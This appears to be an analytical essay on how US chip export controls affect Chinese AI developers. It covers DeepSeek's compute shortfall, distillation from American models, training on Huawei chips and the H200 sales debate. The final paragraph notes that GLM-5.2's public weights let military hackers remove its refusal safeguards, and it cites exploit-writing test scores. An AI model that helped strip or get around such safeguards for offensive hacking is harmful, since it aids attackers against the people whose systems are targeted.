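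The most detailed statement comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, though the company has not confirmed it. He spoke to investors for nearly four hours in May 2026, and a transcript spread online in July. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript and that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round, partly because online reports of the comments had frustrated Liang. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, obtained the transcript, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them it was genuine, so the remarks are very probably real.

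Liang attributed every visible difference between Chinese and American AI, including in talent, to computing resources. According to the minutes reported in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind its American rivals, with about a twentieth of their compute. It had the equivalent of some 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Twenty times that is 400,000, a plausible total for a leading American developer, since xAI had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s in Memphis at the end of 2025.

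Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, even with all of the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) it was raising. Such a model would need 50,000 GB300s. These would cost about $2.2 billion at the $43,000 Indosat paid for each Blackwell chip, and $4 billion even at $80,000 each. DeepSeek could therefore have paid for the chips if it had been free to buy them at such prices. But Liang added that his figure left out research and that running the finished model would be too expensive.

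Liang had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was asking investors for money to buy compute. But he also told them that DeepSeek trails in the later stages of training mainly because it lacks high-quality examples written or checked by people (translation by The Low Down, 2026). He said Chinese companies had started producing such examples only about six months earlier, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast they could expand this work.

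### Warnings since the November rule

The November 2026 rule on remote access should provide better evidence of how compute limits affect Chinese AI, because it removes one large source of compute at a known date. So far there are only predictions. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays insider accounts reported by Reuters and The Information. According to these accounts, if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the time between its leading models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 would arrive in mid-2027. Nvidia chips abroad had reportedly been decisive for K3. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was now aiming for the end of the year, and the release could be delayed further.

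An average Chinese company should expect less than a doubling of the time its work takes. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. A developer that lost a third of its chips would need nine months for work that now takes six. Moonshot may depend more on foreign chips than other companies do. K4 would also take more work than K3, since *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that it would be significantly larger.

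Moonshot was losing access to American models at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had shut the company out, which made it harder to train on their models' answers. If K4 is late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the chip rule caused.

Listed companies have been more cautious, but they speak on the record to shareholders they are not allowed to mislead. Alibaba warned on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training timelines of Tencent's next models.

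Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, only one month more than the eight CAISI measured before the rule.

### Cheaper training

If the lag depended on compute alone, it would be much longer. McGuire writes that the compute used in a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with a twentieth of the leaders' compute would be about 25 months behind. This comparison is rough, because total compute is not the same as the compute used in one training run, but the measured lag is so much shorter that something else must be making up the difference.

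One explanation is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of a model for each token. The usual estimate of training compute is

operations = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Cunningham (2026) calculates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations. Using all its weights for every token would have taken 33 times as many. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger. If Moonshot trained it on a similar amount of text, it needed slightly more than twice as many operations as LongCat, or about a quarter of the 10²⁶ that American rules once treated as the threshold for a frontier model.

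Epoch AI estimates that training the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The model scored 145 on Epoch's capabilities index. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with roughly 120 times as much compute, although Epoch labels that compute figure speculative. Such efficiency helps Chinese developers keep up, but it gives them no lasting advantage because American developers can also use efficient designs and have more chips to use them on.

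### Learning from American models

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model writes out its reasoning, the developer's model can learn that too. This is much cheaper than paying experts for good answers or having a model attempt each problem many times. Distilled answers can partly replace the high-quality examples that Liang said DeepSeek lacked. The developer still has to do the initial training on ordinary text, which takes the most chips.

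Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. To make one, an outsider would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers. American officials and companies can count suspicious requests, but they can't measure what a developer learned from them. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot both extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware for K3. If both allegations are true, even this one model's success has at least two causes, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

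The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is much weaker at hacking than its general scores imply. That would make sense if American models refuse many hacking requests, leaving few answers to copy.

Distillation could also produce a steady lag without any chip controls. An imitator can't start collecting a stronger model's answers until that model is available, and then needs some months to train on them. One would expect a fast follower to trail by four to eight months, whatever its supply of chips.

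### Training on Chinese chips

Meituan trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham infers from the chips' small memory that they were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar, and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and well below Moonshot's Kimi K3. Meituan and Moonshot differ in more than their chips, so the gap between their models is weak evidence about hardware, but LongCat shows that Chinese developers can complete a very large training run without Nvidia chips.

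Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does the work of three to five of Huawei's latest chips when answering users and eight to ten in training, partly because the chips lose more time to communication and failures during training. A final training run the size of K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips and about five days on 50,000 GB300s, not counting earlier experiments.

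These ratios make one of Liang's figures look optimistic. He equated the 50,000 GB300s needed for the largest kind of model with 200,000 Huawei chips, a ratio of four to one. At eight or ten to one, the same model would need 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips, more than the 320,000 or so 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training.

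### Whether to sell H200s to China

Supporters of selling H200s argue that developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them. Huawei would lose customers, revenue and the improvements that come from heavy use, while Nvidia would earn money for research on its next chips. According to McGuire, China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If the United States refuses to sell, they argue, Chinese companies will have to build a complete alternative that Washington could never cut off and that China might later export. The H200 is also an older chip, so China would still not have access to the best American hardware.

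Some later developments support this argument. According to the minutes that Zhang saw, DeepSeek has written its own programming language to depend less on Nvidia's CUDA software, losing 1 or 2% in performance. After the November rule, Lau said that all Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on domestic chips.

But sales might not have prevented the shift. Liang thinks CUDA is becoming less dominant because AI can now write much of the software that other chips need, and AI could do that with or without H200 sales. Beijing also reportedly urged companies to pause H200 purchases in January, when Washington was ready to allow them. And if production capacity limits Huawei more than demand does, as Liang told investors, imported H200s would take few orders away from it. The research argument is weak for a similar reason, since Nvidia already sells nearly everything it can make.

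McGuire argues against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own annual chip production could provide until 2028 or 2029. If four companies shared them equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one running in late 2025. McGuire thinks this would help Chinese laboratories catch up and let Chinese cloud companies compete abroad. Huawei could not supply the same computing power, because even if it increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

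McGuire's estimate of Huawei's weakness has held up well. Under McGuire's most generous assumptions, Huawei would have about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and Epoch AI now expects slightly less. Three million H200s would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. They would also have more than doubled the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese users could access in April, which was 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

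But the three million was an assumption about how many chips Nvidia might ship, and there is no sign that nearly that many arrived. By November, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" H200s. McGuire also thought Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Beijing's reported reluctance to accept the H200 makes it more likely that it really prefers domestic chips, though it could have been holding out for Blackwell. McGuire also cited a forecast that spending by China's large cloud companies would stay roughly flat, but Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

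The policy therefore did not test either side's main prediction, because China did not receive enough H200s to transform its chip supply or to show whether steady access would have kept its developers using Nvidia chips.

### Serving users and military use

Chip limits can hurt a company's service even after it has trained a good model. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because it lacked the compute to serve them. This is direct evidence of a shortage, though demand for a popular new model can also overwhelm a company that faces no export controls.

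Limits on compute affect companies differently. Liang told investors that demand, not compute, would ultimately limit DeepSeek's sales to businesses. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly has could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran its smaller model, against current demand of 3 to 10 trillion. A developer can therefore move its users to Huawei chips and free its Nvidia chips for research. When a company doesn't have enough chips of either kind, as Lin described at Alibaba, serving users also slows work on its next model.

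There is much less evidence about military use. The armed forces can use models that companies have already trained. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fit on five eight-chip H100 servers. That is 40 chips, fewer than the 56 that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes. Limits strict enough to delay Moonshot by half a year would do little to stop a military laboratory from running Moonshot's latest model.

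The controls could still weaken military AI indirectly, by making the best available Chinese model worse than it would have been. Hacking is one ability armed forces would want. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, Chinese military hackers can use its full hacking ability and remove any safeguards that would make it refuse.
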